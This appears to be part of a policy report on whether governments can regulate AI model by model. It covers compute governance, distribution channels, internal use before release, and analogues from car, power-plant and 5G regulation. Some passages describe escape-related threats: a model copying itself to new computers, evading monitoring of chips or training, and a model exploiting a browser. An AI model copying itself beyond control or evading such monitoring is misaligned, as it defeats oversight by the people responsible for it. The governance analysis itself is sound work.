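Some of the knowledge becomes public. For instance, both frontier companies and smaller groups have published methods for training a model across separate clusters of chips. A government can restrict new research on the subject, but people who have read the published methods will still know them.

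Distillation passes on a model's abilities more directly. The developer has an existing model write solutions to many problems, discards the wrong solutions and trains a new model on the rest. The new model may keep the abilities it learned this way long after the old model is gone. A competitor can do much the same without access to the weights if it can buy enough answers from the old model.

AI models also write most of the leading companies' code, including code for building their successors. This casts doubt on the second premise of the recurring-window argument, that nobody depends on a new model before its release, because the developer's own researchers may have depended on it for weeks. If officials stopped the model at that stage, they would disrupt work on the next one too, giving the company a stronger reason to resist.

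Conditions on a model that can speed up AI research are therefore easiest to impose before the company starts using it internally. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small voluntary step in this direction, and the tests proposed in the SAFE AI Act would go further.

### The closing window

At a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Barnett presented *The Closing Window*, a paper on whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to developing more capable AI.

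Barnett starts from a plan in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that made the ban easier to evade, and each state could check that the others were complying. People could keep using existing models as long as none was catastrophically dangerous. Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, or if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm.

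He then lists 15 developments that could make the plan more difficult or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Ways to fool the monitoring of chips | Existing chips that nobody can track; new chip production that nobody can track | |
| Limits on training | | Training across many small clusters; failed restrictions on research | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including longer reasoning |
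| Dangerous models | | | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate by itself |
| Politics | AI companies' influence; states that refuse inspection; weak enforcement | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | |

The hardware problems are probably the easiest to prevent today. Most AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, and very few factories make the most advanced chips. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Smuggled chips are harder to find because they leave no formal records, and a state that expects a ban may stockpile chips beforehand. States may also refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. If states didn't trust chip monitoring at all, they could as a last resort disconnect their chips and let rivals check that they had done so, but that would also stop people from using safe models.

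Limits on training could fail even if officials found every large data centre. A developer might spread a large training run over many clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. Governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic. They have no comparable response to algorithms that need less computing power. Barnett thinks controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model.

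The greatest change for regulators comes when someone trains a frontier model, even if they never release it. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a copy can run on just a few. Governments would then have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy is gone. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and the weights of even the largest downloadable models take up only about a terabyte.

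Releasing a model's weights makes this worse. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a test by Epoch AI, the downloadable model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It did this by studying security fixes that the developers had published but users hadn't yet received. GLM 5.3 is presumably far from catastrophically dangerous in Barnett's sense, but nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. A model that could also find computers to run on and copy itself to them would be even harder to stop.

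Barnett considers most of the political problems reversible. Leaders who refuse inspections today might accept them if they came to fear a race to catastrophe, and he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. He is less optimistic about society's dependence on AI, which would make restraint harder, although a plan that let people keep their existing models would make it less difficult.

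Everything in the right-hand column is information, either a method or a model's weights. Governments can seize chips and change laws, but they can't reliably get back information that people have copied. So the know-how that passes from one generation to the next is a more lasting obstacle to restraint than the data centres, even though the data centres cost far more.

### Keeping the option open

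Barnett makes five recommendations. The first is for governments to find out where existing chips are, crack down on smuggling and put location checks on the next generation of chips. He would also limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from cloud companies instead. The second is to keep the number of chip producers small, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment.

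Third, governments should pay for or require better ways of monitoring chips, so that inspectors can tell training from ordinary use. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers describes early work on this, including a method for detecting training without reading everything on a chip. Barnett wants systems that could withstand attacks by a state, which existing prototypes aren't yet guaranteed to do. Fourth, governments should require developers to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of hardware, and should protect whistleblowers. Last, they should pursue diplomacy, above all between the United States and China, perhaps starting by exchanging information about large data centres.

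Barnett considers the drawbacks of these measures relatively small today. That is true of some, but the limit on direct sales would push more customers towards the five companies that already own most of the world's computing power. Those companies would gain revenue and political influence, and Barnett himself lists AI companies' influence as an obstacle to restraint.

Barnett's advice also conflicts with Collingridge's preference for many small units over a few large ones. Collingridge worried about the cost of changing course, which is high when a single site costs $35 billion. Barnett wants officials to be able to see and control what happens, which is easier with fewer sites. A government that follows Barnett will find it easier to order computing power to be shut down, but carrying out the order will be more expensive.

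Barnett also says that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, such as how many untracked chips would be too many, and concludes that governments should act early. This conclusion is open to Croy's objection that nobody can judge how much to spend on avoiding a danger they can't foresee. Barnett's argument works best for measures that would be useful anyway, such as reporting requirements, and less well for expensive ones.

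The argument that governments get repeated chances to regulate holds up better against Barnett's paper than one might expect, at least for hardware. His proposal for location checks relies on chip turnover, since each new generation is a chance to add a mechanism that the last one lacked. At current growth rates, the new chips would provide most of the world's computing power within about a year.

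The recurring opportunity to regulate models might end for good after some future generation. Suppose that each new generation has a probability p of including a model that makes restraint impossible. The chance that restraint is still possible after n generations is then (1 − p)^n. With three generations a year, that chance would be 63% after three years if p were 5%, and 83% if p were 2%. These numbers are only an illustration, because Barnett gives no such probabilities and the risk would probably rise as models improved.

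The difference matters most when a government is deciding what it can postpone. If it only wants better misuse filters, it can miss one model and try again with the next, though the first may do harm in the meantime. But if it may one day want to halt development, it can't count on another chance, because the model it let through might make a halt impossible.

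## Distribution channels that carry over

A company that has trained a new model can usually release it through products that people already use, and most of those users get it without doing anything. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, counts this among the company's main strengths because new capabilities have "a direct route to customers through products they already use". These products carry over from one model to the next, as chips and staff do.

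### How a new model reaches people

| Channel | Example | Who chooses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Search | AI Mode, a conversational version of Google Search | Google |
| Chat application | ChatGPT | OpenAI by default, though paying users can pick from a menu |
| Office and coding software | Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot | The software company, often with some choice for the customer |
| Cloud marketplace | Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds | The customer, from what the cloud company offers |
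| Programming interface | Other companies' software that calls OpenAI's models | The customer's programmers, unless they use a name that OpenAI can redirect |

Most people who use search never choose a model. In July, Google's chief executive described its AI features as "one seamless search experience" (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*), and someone who types in a question may not know that a model answers it, or which model it is.

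Office software can stay in use when its AI model or the model's supplier changes. Microsoft built its Copilot for office work on OpenAI's models and added Anthropic's in September 2025. Microsoft is no longer among the leading AI developers, but it still strongly influences which models office workers use.

When a customer uses a programming interface, its software sends each request to a named model. Some names refer to a single version until the model's developer shuts it down. Others are aliases, which the developer can point at a newer version, so the customer's software may start to behave differently even though the customer hasn't changed it.

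A single release can reach some users only when they request it and others through a product they already use. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, programmers had to request it by name. But in ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, and Codex, an agent for programming, Terra replaced an option that had used GPT-6.1 Sol for some subscribers, according to OpenAI's release notes, *ملاحظات الإصدار* (2026). ChatGPT Work had launched with GPT-5.6 less than four months earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

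### From announcement to mass use

Google announced Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a fast and inexpensive model for everyday tasks, on 12 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, 2026). It began giving the model to all Search users worldwide the same day. Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026) reports that Google called this the biggest model upgrade to Search so far. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026) adds that Hydrogen was also available to all Gemini app users, programmers and business customers.

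All of these audiences existed before the model did. AI Mode had more than 1 billion monthly users in July, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. The Gemini app had 950 million that month and 1 billion by late October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

These figures are for users of the products, not of Hydrogen. But even if each of AI Mode's billion monthly users opened it on only one day a month, more than 30 million people would use it on an average day, so Hydrogen very probably had tens of millions of users within days of its announcement.

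These users had depended on Google Search for years, but not necessarily on Hydrogen. If officials had ordered Google to withdraw Hydrogen on 13 November, Google could have restored the previous model, and most people would have lost only somewhat better answers. Attachment to a particular model takes longer to form, as it did with GPT-4o. However, a failure in Hydrogen could still have affected all of these users at once.

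A model released through existing distribution channels has users from the day it is announced. A government that wants to set terms before anyone relies on the model therefore has to do nearly all of its work before that day.

The strongest models spread more slowly. When Google brought Gemini 4 Carbon, its most capable model, to AI Mode, it limited access to subscribers on its top plan (Kanchwala, *Google Brings Gemini 4 Carbon To AI Mode In Search*). A year earlier, Google had used Gemini 3 in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, only for the hardest questions. It later made Gemini 3 the default there for everyone (Engadget, *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*). Cost is probably much of the reason, since answering a billion people's everyday questions with the best model available would be expensive.

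OpenAI took about five weeks to bring GPT-6 to everyone. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but not to people on the free or cheapest plans (Aletihad's *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026)). In early October it gave higher-paying ChatGPT users GPT-6 Sol, a version for everyday conversation. Everyone else was due to get GPT-6 Luna a day later, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6* (2026), which reports that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

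Those five weeks could be useful to a regulator, because relatively few people have access to a powerful model before related models reach the public. But Luna and Astra are different models, so good behaviour in one is only partial evidence of how the other will behave.

The audience also grows between releases. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February, according to CTV News. A model that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in October could reach about a third more people than one it added in February, regardless of either model's quality.

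### What ties customers to a provider

The best evidence on default placement comes from search engines. In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default. Those contracts covered about half of all American searches. Bing had about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. That share may overstate the effect of default placement, because people who dislike Bing may avoid Edge.

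*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that better separates the possible reasons people stay with Google. When the economists made Google users on desktop computers choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, so the effort of switching can't have been holding many people back. But when they paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, about a third wanted to keep it. When they changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back. People stayed with Google largely because they hadn't tried the alternative or weren't paying attention.

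If AI products are similar, a company that puts each new model into a popular product will keep most of its users even when a rival's model is somewhat better. The court seems to have had this in mind in September 2025, when it barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts for the Gemini app as well as for search. Unless an appeal changes the order, it will last six years, or about 18 generations of models at the current pace, and will apply whichever model the app uses.

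Businesses face more practical obstacles to switching. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers switched cloud provider in a year, and partly blamed technical incompatibilities and fees for moving data out. But these obstacles tie businesses to Amazon or Microsoft more than to an AI developer, because a company can often change models without leaving its cloud.

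There is less evidence on switching between developers. On OpenRouter, where switching is easy, Fradkin found that many applications used several models at once. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) found that businesses were more loyal. In the past year, 11% had changed provider, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider, and the rest had changed nothing. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and surveys like this go out of date quickly. Still, if 11% of customers leave each year, a provider keeps about 96% of its customers through a four-month generation (0.89^(1/3)).

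Stored data and integrations should make an AI service harder to leave over time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describe memories that shape later conversations, scheduled tasks that start when a message arrives in Gmail or Slack, and websites that customers build and host in ChatGPT. A customer who moves to Claude would have to rebuild the tasks and would probably lose much of the accumulated memory, although files connected from Dropbox or Google Drive would remain where they were.

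OpenAI's distribution channels carry over from one model to the next. A customer whose scheduled tasks ran on GPT-5.6 doesn't have to rebuild them for Astra. Replacing the model can therefore take almost no work, even for a customer who would find it hard to replace OpenAI.

People also tend to use ChatGPT more the longer they have it. Friar reports that people on individual plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried about twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its customers as committed, and the average may be higher partly because light users had left. But at OpenAI's recent pace, six months would include two or three releases of leading models, so people evidently keep up the habit when the model changes.

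The more customers use several providers, however, the less disruption a regulator causes by acting against a single model. A business that already splits its work between Claude and Gemini can move all of it to one if a government stops the other.

### Changing a model after release

When people use a model through ChatGPT or Google Search, each request goes to computers that the provider controls, and users don't receive a copy of the model. The provider can therefore add a filter, restrict who may use the model or remove it, and each of these changes affects every user at once. This is evidence against the claim, made in reply to the recurring-window argument, that distribution is one more thing that resists control.

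The safeguards on a widely used AI model need not be hard to change. OpenAI monitors Astra, and if it detects that an agent may have misread a user's instructions, it may pause or stop the conversation until the user has reviewed it. More drastically, Anthropic withdrew Fable within hours of a government letter. Collingridge's control problem, that a technology becomes hard to change once it is widely used, is therefore much milder for AI safeguards than it was for cars.

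But the provider holds this control, so a government needs the provider's cooperation or a legal power to direct it. A company can also loosen a filter as quickly as it can tighten one. Such a change may not count as a new model or a substantial modification, so a law that requires a report at each release could miss it. Outsiders may also struggle to investigate a harmful answer if the provider has since put a different model behind the same product name.

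Governments can get around this by regulating the channel. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large search engines, including Google's, to assess the risks they pose to society, both every year and before adding a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The duty applies to Search whatever model it uses, so it does not depend on a compute threshold or a definition of a new model. But Google makes the first judgement about whether something like Hydrogen is such a feature. The Act also does nothing about a model that never appears in a large search engine or online platform.

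Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't change the copies people have downloaded. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the filters the company adds later, and can train it to stop refusing requests. A government could still tell cloud companies and app stores to stop offering the model. That would affect most ordinary users, who don't run models themselves, but not an attacker who already had a copy.

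### Use inside the company before release

A company can use a model internally before releasing it to customers. Friar reports that in mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agent labour for every workday of human labour. An agent's workday may be worth much more or much less than a person's, however, and the figure doesn't distinguish released models from unreleased ones. Friar also says that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years.

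An outside review that begins shortly before a model's release can miss weeks of internal use. Suppose a company uses a model internally for ten weeks and gives officials access for the last 30 days before release. When officials first test the model, the company will have been using it for almost six weeks, perhaps partly to develop its successor.

A company's own use of its models can also harm outsiders. The Hugging Face break-in came from an internal test with a way out to the internet and did not depend on a distribution channel.

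Internal use should be easier to stop than public use, since the company employs everyone involved and can tell them to stop. In August, for example, OpenAI suspended internal work with Astra that fell short of its new rules. But it is hard for a government to find out about internal use.

California's SB 53 helps with that by requiring large developers to cover catastrophic risks from internal use in their safety frameworks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months, which is roughly once per generation. But the law doesn't require a transparency report on a new model until the developer makes the model available to others, so the public may learn nothing about the model during the weeks of internal use. New York's RAISE Act will probably work much the same way.

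EU law is less clear. Most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer puts the model on the EU market. The Act's preamble would exempt a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A preamble guides interpretation but doesn't create duties, and lawyers could argue about whether a model that writes the code for ChatGPT is "essential" to it. The duty to notify the Commission that a model will cross the compute threshold is more useful here, because it can apply before anyone has used the model, even inside the company.

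The 30-day window for the US government's voluntary review ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, so the review doesn't limit what the developer does with the model before then. Of the bills before Congress, the SAFE AI Act addresses this earlier use most directly, because its tests would come before internal use.

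## Earlier technologies regulated one generation at a time

Governments regulated products one generation at a time long before AI. They often write strict rules for new equipment and exempt existing equipment or give it longer to comply, as the EU did with older AI models. Economists call this vintage-differentiated regulation. In the United States, such rules cover many areas, including cars, power plants, buildings and workplace safety.

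Stavins explains why the approach is so popular in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2005) and again in a 2006 law-journal article. Building pollution controls into a new plant is usually cheaper than adding them to an old one. It also seems unfair to change the rules for things people have already built or bought. Existing owners can also organise against new rules. In the 1960s, California's drivers defeated a plan to make them retrofit their cars, but future buyers of new cars never formed a similar lobby. The recurring-window argument likewise relies on a product having few defenders before it has users.

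### American cars

The Clean Air Act of 1970 ordered a 90% cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by the 1975 model year, compared with 1970 models. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90% from 1971 levels by 1976. The limits didn't apply to older cars, and *Milestones*, a chronology from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives them as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile.

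Nobody yet knew how to mass-produce such cars. MECA, a trade association for makers of emission controls, explains in *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* that lawmakers knew this and hoped to force the industry to develop the technology. A rudimentary catalytic converter, a device that turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones, had existed since the late 1950s. But Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* recounts that the government accused carmakers of conspiring for years to keep such technology off the market. From 1969, a legal settlement barred the carmakers from sharing research on emissions. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* says this created an information vacuum just as the EPA had to judge what the companies could build.

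The Act let the EPA suspend the standards for one year if carmakers couldn't meet them. Five manufacturers applied and the agency refused, but a federal appeals court sent the case back. The EPA then granted the extra year in April 1973 in its *Decision of the Administrator* (1973). In 1974 Congress postponed the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits again at the industry's request, according to AutoInformed's *Earth Day Milestones*. By March 1975 carmakers wanted another year, according to a magazine article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1975). Congress revised the timetable again in 1977, and the full limits took effect in 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide.

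Limits on nitrogen oxides took longer still to tighten. EHSO's *The development and chronology of autmobile emissions reductions efforts* lists limits of 2.0 grams per mile from 1977, 1.0 from 1981 and 0.6 from 1994. The 1994 limit was close to the 0.4 that Congress had wanted by 1976. The government had a new chance to tighten the rules with each model year, but carmakers could also use it to ask for more time.

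Even so, the weaker interim limits were strict enough that carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in 1975. Lead ruins the converters, so the EPA also required new cars that had them to run on unleaded petrol, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* describes. A rule about new cars therefore changed the fuel supply too. The EPA reports that lead levels in the air fell by 94% between 1980 and 1999.

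The benefits spread only as fast as people replaced their cars. Suppose every car lasts 15 years, owners replace a fifteenth of the fleet each year, and new cars pollute 90% less. The fleet's emissions then fall by 6% of their original level each year (0.9/15), or 30% after five years and 60% after ten. If cars last 20 years, emissions fall by only 45% after ten years.

The rule also slowed replacement, because cleaner cars cost more and some people kept their old ones. Stavins reports the economist Howard Gruenspecht's estimates that the standards for 1981 models reduced new car sales by 2 to 5% over five years. For the first four years, total carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than they would have been without the new standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher, while nitrogen oxides fell from the start. By 1990, carbon monoxide was 4.5% lower than it would have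 been without the standards, and hydrocarbons were 15% lower. Gruenspecht calculated that a $250 bounty for scrapping 15-year-old cars would have given better results than the standards alone.

Gruenspecht later found that California's requirement that carmakers sell some electric cars from 1998 would have had a worse effect. Carmakers would have spread the cost over all their models, new car sales would have fallen by 2 to 3%, and the extra pollution from older cars would have outweighed the benefit of the electric ones.

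In the long run, the limits on new cars worked very well. Cars on American roads are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026). The big carmakers survived and Americans still depend on driving, but Congress had only set out to clean up the exhaust.

### American power plants

Congress took a similar approach to power plants in the 1970s. Under a programme called New Source Review, a company that built a large new plant had to install the best available pollution controls. Existing plants were exempt until their owners modified them in a way that increased emissions. Lawmakers presumably expected pollution to fall as companies replaced old plants with cleaner ones.

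The exemption gave companies a reason to keep the old plants. In Stavins's model, a machine brings in net revenue N each year, before maintenance, and costs C(t) to maintain at age t. C rises as the machine wears out. In a competitive industry, the owner retires it at age T, when

C(T) = N.

If a rule makes new machines more expensive, companies buy fewer of them, so output falls and its price rises until a new machine is worth buying again. The higher price also makes old machines worth running for longer.

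Suppose an old plant costs $30 million a year to run, and that cost rises by $2 million every year. A new plant costs $40 million a year, including the cost of building it. The owner will replace the old plant after five years, when both cost the same. If a rule requires new plants to have equipment that adds $10 million a year, the new plant will cost $50 million a year, and the owner will wait ten years instead.

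Suppose the old plant emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, a new plant without the equipment emits 40, and a new plant with it emits 10. The totals are as follows.

| | No rule | Rule for new plants only |
|---|---|---|
| Old plant closes after | 5 years | 10 years |
| Emissions over 10 years | 700 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| Emissions over 20 years | 1,100 tonnes | 1,100 tonnes |
| Emissions over 30 years | 1,500 tonnes | 1,200 tonnes |

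In this example, the rule makes no difference to pollution for the first five years, increases it for the next five, and takes another ten to offset the increase. The delay in replacing old equipment is a/m, where a is the yearly cost the rule adds to new equipment and m is how much the yearly cost of keeping the old equipment rises each year. Here it is 10/2, or five years. If the old plant's yearly costs rose by $20 million each year, the delay would be only six months. If the rule also added $10 million a year to the cost of old plants, the owner would replace the plant after five years, as they would without the rule.

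Real power plants behaved much as the model predicts. One study that Stavins reviews found that environmental regulation made the average plant more than 22% older between 1969 and 1983. Another found that regulation delayed the retirement of old plants and harmed air quality. But the first study mostly found no significant link between a plant's age and its emissions, perhaps because new coal plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s. So the evidence that the rules kept old plants open is stronger than the evidence that they increased pollution.

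The rules also affected which plants companies used most. After 1977, new coal plants had to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke. Scrubbers were so expensive to run that many older plants without them were cheaper to operate. When demand was low, companies tended to run the old plants at full capacity and cut back the new ones.

The rules on modifications also led some owners to put off improving old plants. A company could repair an old plant without losing its exemption, but a major upgrade might bring it under the rules for new plants. Officials compared a plant's past emissions with its projected emissions after the work. A more efficient plant would probably run for more hours, so an upgrade could count as increasing emissions even if it reduced pollution across the region. In 1999 the government took action against several electricity companies that it accused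 of passing off major upgrades as routine maintenance.

New Source Review made new plants cleaner, but the old plants, which produced most of the pollution, kept their exemptions. Stavins prefers rules that give old and new plants the same reason to cut emissions. Congress adopted one in 1990, when it capped total sulphur dioxide emissions and let companies trade permits. Owners of old plants then had to consider the cost of their pollution when deciding whether to keep the plants running.

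Existing companies don't always want to face the same rules as newcomers. Stavins points out that strict rules for newcomers protect existing companies from competition, and that firms with no plans to expand benefit most. Environmental groups often supported the same strict standards because they looked like progress.

### Mobile networks

Britain and the United States, by contrast, wanted to remove the Chinese supplier Huawei, which they considered a security risk, from their mobile networks. The arrival of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile technology, seemed a good time to do it because operators were about to buy new equipment anyway.

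In January 2020 Britain barred Huawei from the core of 5G networks, the central systems that direct traffic, and limited it to 35% of the access network, which connects phones to masts. In May the United States cut off Huawei's supply of chips based on American technology. British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for Huawei's products, and in July ministers decided to remove them completely (UK government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, 2020). The government later issued binding orders to 35 operators (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022).

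| British deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2020 | Stop buying new Huawei equipment for 5G |
| 28 January 2023 | Remove Huawei from sites important to national security |
| 31 October 2023 | Limit Huawei to 35% of full-fibre access networks |
| 31 December 2023 | Remove Huawei from network cores |
| End of 2027 | Remove Huawei from 5G networks entirely |

Early 5G could not work without 4G, as the technology chiefs of the operators BT and Vodafone explained in the Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). Operators had been able to install 4G separately from 3G, and a phone that lost its 4G signal switched to 3G. But with early 5G, a phone used the 4G and 5G networks at once, and the equipment for both had to come from the same supplier. Huawei had provided about two-thirds of BT's 4G access network and a third of Vodafone's. An operator that wanted another company's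 5G equipment at those sites had to replace the 4G equipment too.

This made a routine upgrade much more expensive. Adding 5G to an existing site took it out of service for a day or two, while replacing everything took it out for two to three weeks. Vodafone had about 6,000 sites to replace. BT expected to visit 4,000 extra sites just to meet the 35% limit. Civil Service World's *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost* reported that the minister responsible had said there was no plan to remove Huawei from older networks, because he saw no security risk in them. Operators had to remove much of that equipment anyway.

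The government expected all its restrictions on Huawei to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. Computer Weekly's *Huawei technology banned from UK national comms infrastructure* attributes up to £1 billion of that cost to the January limits and up to £500 million to the ban on new purchases. Removing equipment operators had already installed would cost hundreds of millions more.

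In January, BT estimated that the 35% limit would cost it £500 million, and it didn't raise that figure when the government ordered complete removal. Mobile equipment usually lasts seven or eight years, so BT would have replaced much of it by 2027 anyway. Vodafone was in a worse position because it had just modernised its 4G network. Both companies warned MPs that removing everything by 2023 would cause blackouts. They had an interest in a later deadline, but they had also given officials detailed estimates of the work, including street closures and cranes.

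Replacing Huawei equipment has taken longer than planned. City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m* reports that before the 2023 deadline BT had moved about 90% of its 5G data to a core made by the Swedish company Ericsson, and that Vodafone said it had scaled back 5G to pay for the replacements. BT then missed the deadline for clearing its core (ISPreview, *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network*, 2024). *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the work was still taking longer than expected and that London's 5G had fallen behind that of other British cities.

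With a year left, it isn't clear from public information whether Britain will meet the final deadline. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) shows that the telecoms regulator collects progress reports for the government but holds no list of which operators have complied.

The United States began with the opposite problem from Britain's. In November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped authorising new equipment from Huawei and other listed companies, but it left earlier authorisations in place, and many older models remained on sale. The FCC did not ban their import and marketing until June 2026. One organisation told the agency that the older products were often "functionally identical" to the new models it had stopped authorising. Customers may still use what they have already bought, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office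 of Engineering and Technology* (2026).

Congress dealt with equipment already in use by paying operators, mostly small ones, to remove and replace it. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the approved costs at $4.98 billion. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, about 38% of that, and authorised the other $3.08 billion only in December 2024. The FCC borrowed the $3.08 billion from the Treasury and repaid it in September 2026 with proceeds from selling radio frequencies, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) reports.

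Most of the small operators had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By mid-June they had finished 53 of 126 projects, or 42%, and most of the others had extensions. In their latest updates, about 35% reported trouble getting replacement equipment, and smaller numbers blamed labour shortages, bad weather and permit delays. Neenan (2026) notes in *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* that the FCC had recently granted more extensions.

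Both countries have greatly reduced Huawei's role, but neither has finished removing it. 5G had the same operators and customers as 4G, and the same shortage of suppliers. Vodafone's technology chief told MPs that only Ericsson and the Finnish company Nokia could replace Huawei at scale. Samsung wasn't ready because its equipment didn't adequately support the 2G and 3G networks that Britain still ran.

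### When replacement helps a regulator

Cars and power plants make a useful comparison, because the same Clean Air Act set stricter standards for new ones in the same decade. Drivers replaced their cars within a reasonable time, so a rule that slightly slowed replacement still cleaned up the fleet. Power plants last for decades, and the exemption made it profitable to keep them even longer. The mobile networks had shorter-lived equipment and a compulsory removal date, yet removal was still expensive because the new equipment depended on the old. Together the cases suggest three conditions under which a rule for new equipment works well:

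1. The old equipment retires soon.
2. The rule doesn't reward people for keeping it.
3. The new equipment doesn't depend on the old supplier.

| | Old equipment retires soon | No reward for keeping it | New equipment doesn't depend on the old supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Mostly | A small reward | Carmakers stayed, but the rule didn't aim to remove them |
| Power plants | No | A large reward | Yes, but few companies wanted to build |
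| British 5G | Within seven or eight years | Yes, because removal was compulsory | No, where Huawei had supplied 4G |

Dependence on the old supplier matters most when a government wants to remove that supplier. If the government only wants a safer product, the same company can keep making it, as the big carmakers did.

None of these studies is about AI, so applying the conditions to AI models is an inference. Models that companies run on their own computers easily meet the first condition, since developers now often retire them within 12 to 16 months. Downloaded copies don't meet it because nobody can recall them.

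A rule for new models probably gives people little reason to keep old ones, because old models fall behind so quickly. If new safeguards made a model 5% less valuable to customers, and an old model lost 5% of its value relative to new ones every month, the a/m formula implies that customers would delay switching by only about a month. The exception is a rule that treats an improved model as an old one. The EU's extra time for older models seems to cover later versions built on them, which rewards developers for extending an old model. New Source Review instead discouraged owners from improving old plants. In both cases, the company's incentives depend on where officials draw the line between a modification and something new.

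Chips resemble power plants more than models do. If governments required location checks only on new chips, older chips would become more valuable to anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring, and some owners would keep them longer. The effect on ordinary owners should be small if the checks are cheap, because newer chips are much faster.

Whether AI meets the third condition depends on what the government wants. If it wants better safeguards, a developer can add them to its next model without any change of supplier. But if it wants to exclude the developer, the next model wouldn't help much, because it would usually come from the same company. Customers could still move to a competitor more easily than BT could replace its masts, since they would mostly have to change software. But the competitor might have trained its model on the excluded company's output, in which case its model could have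 some of the same faults.
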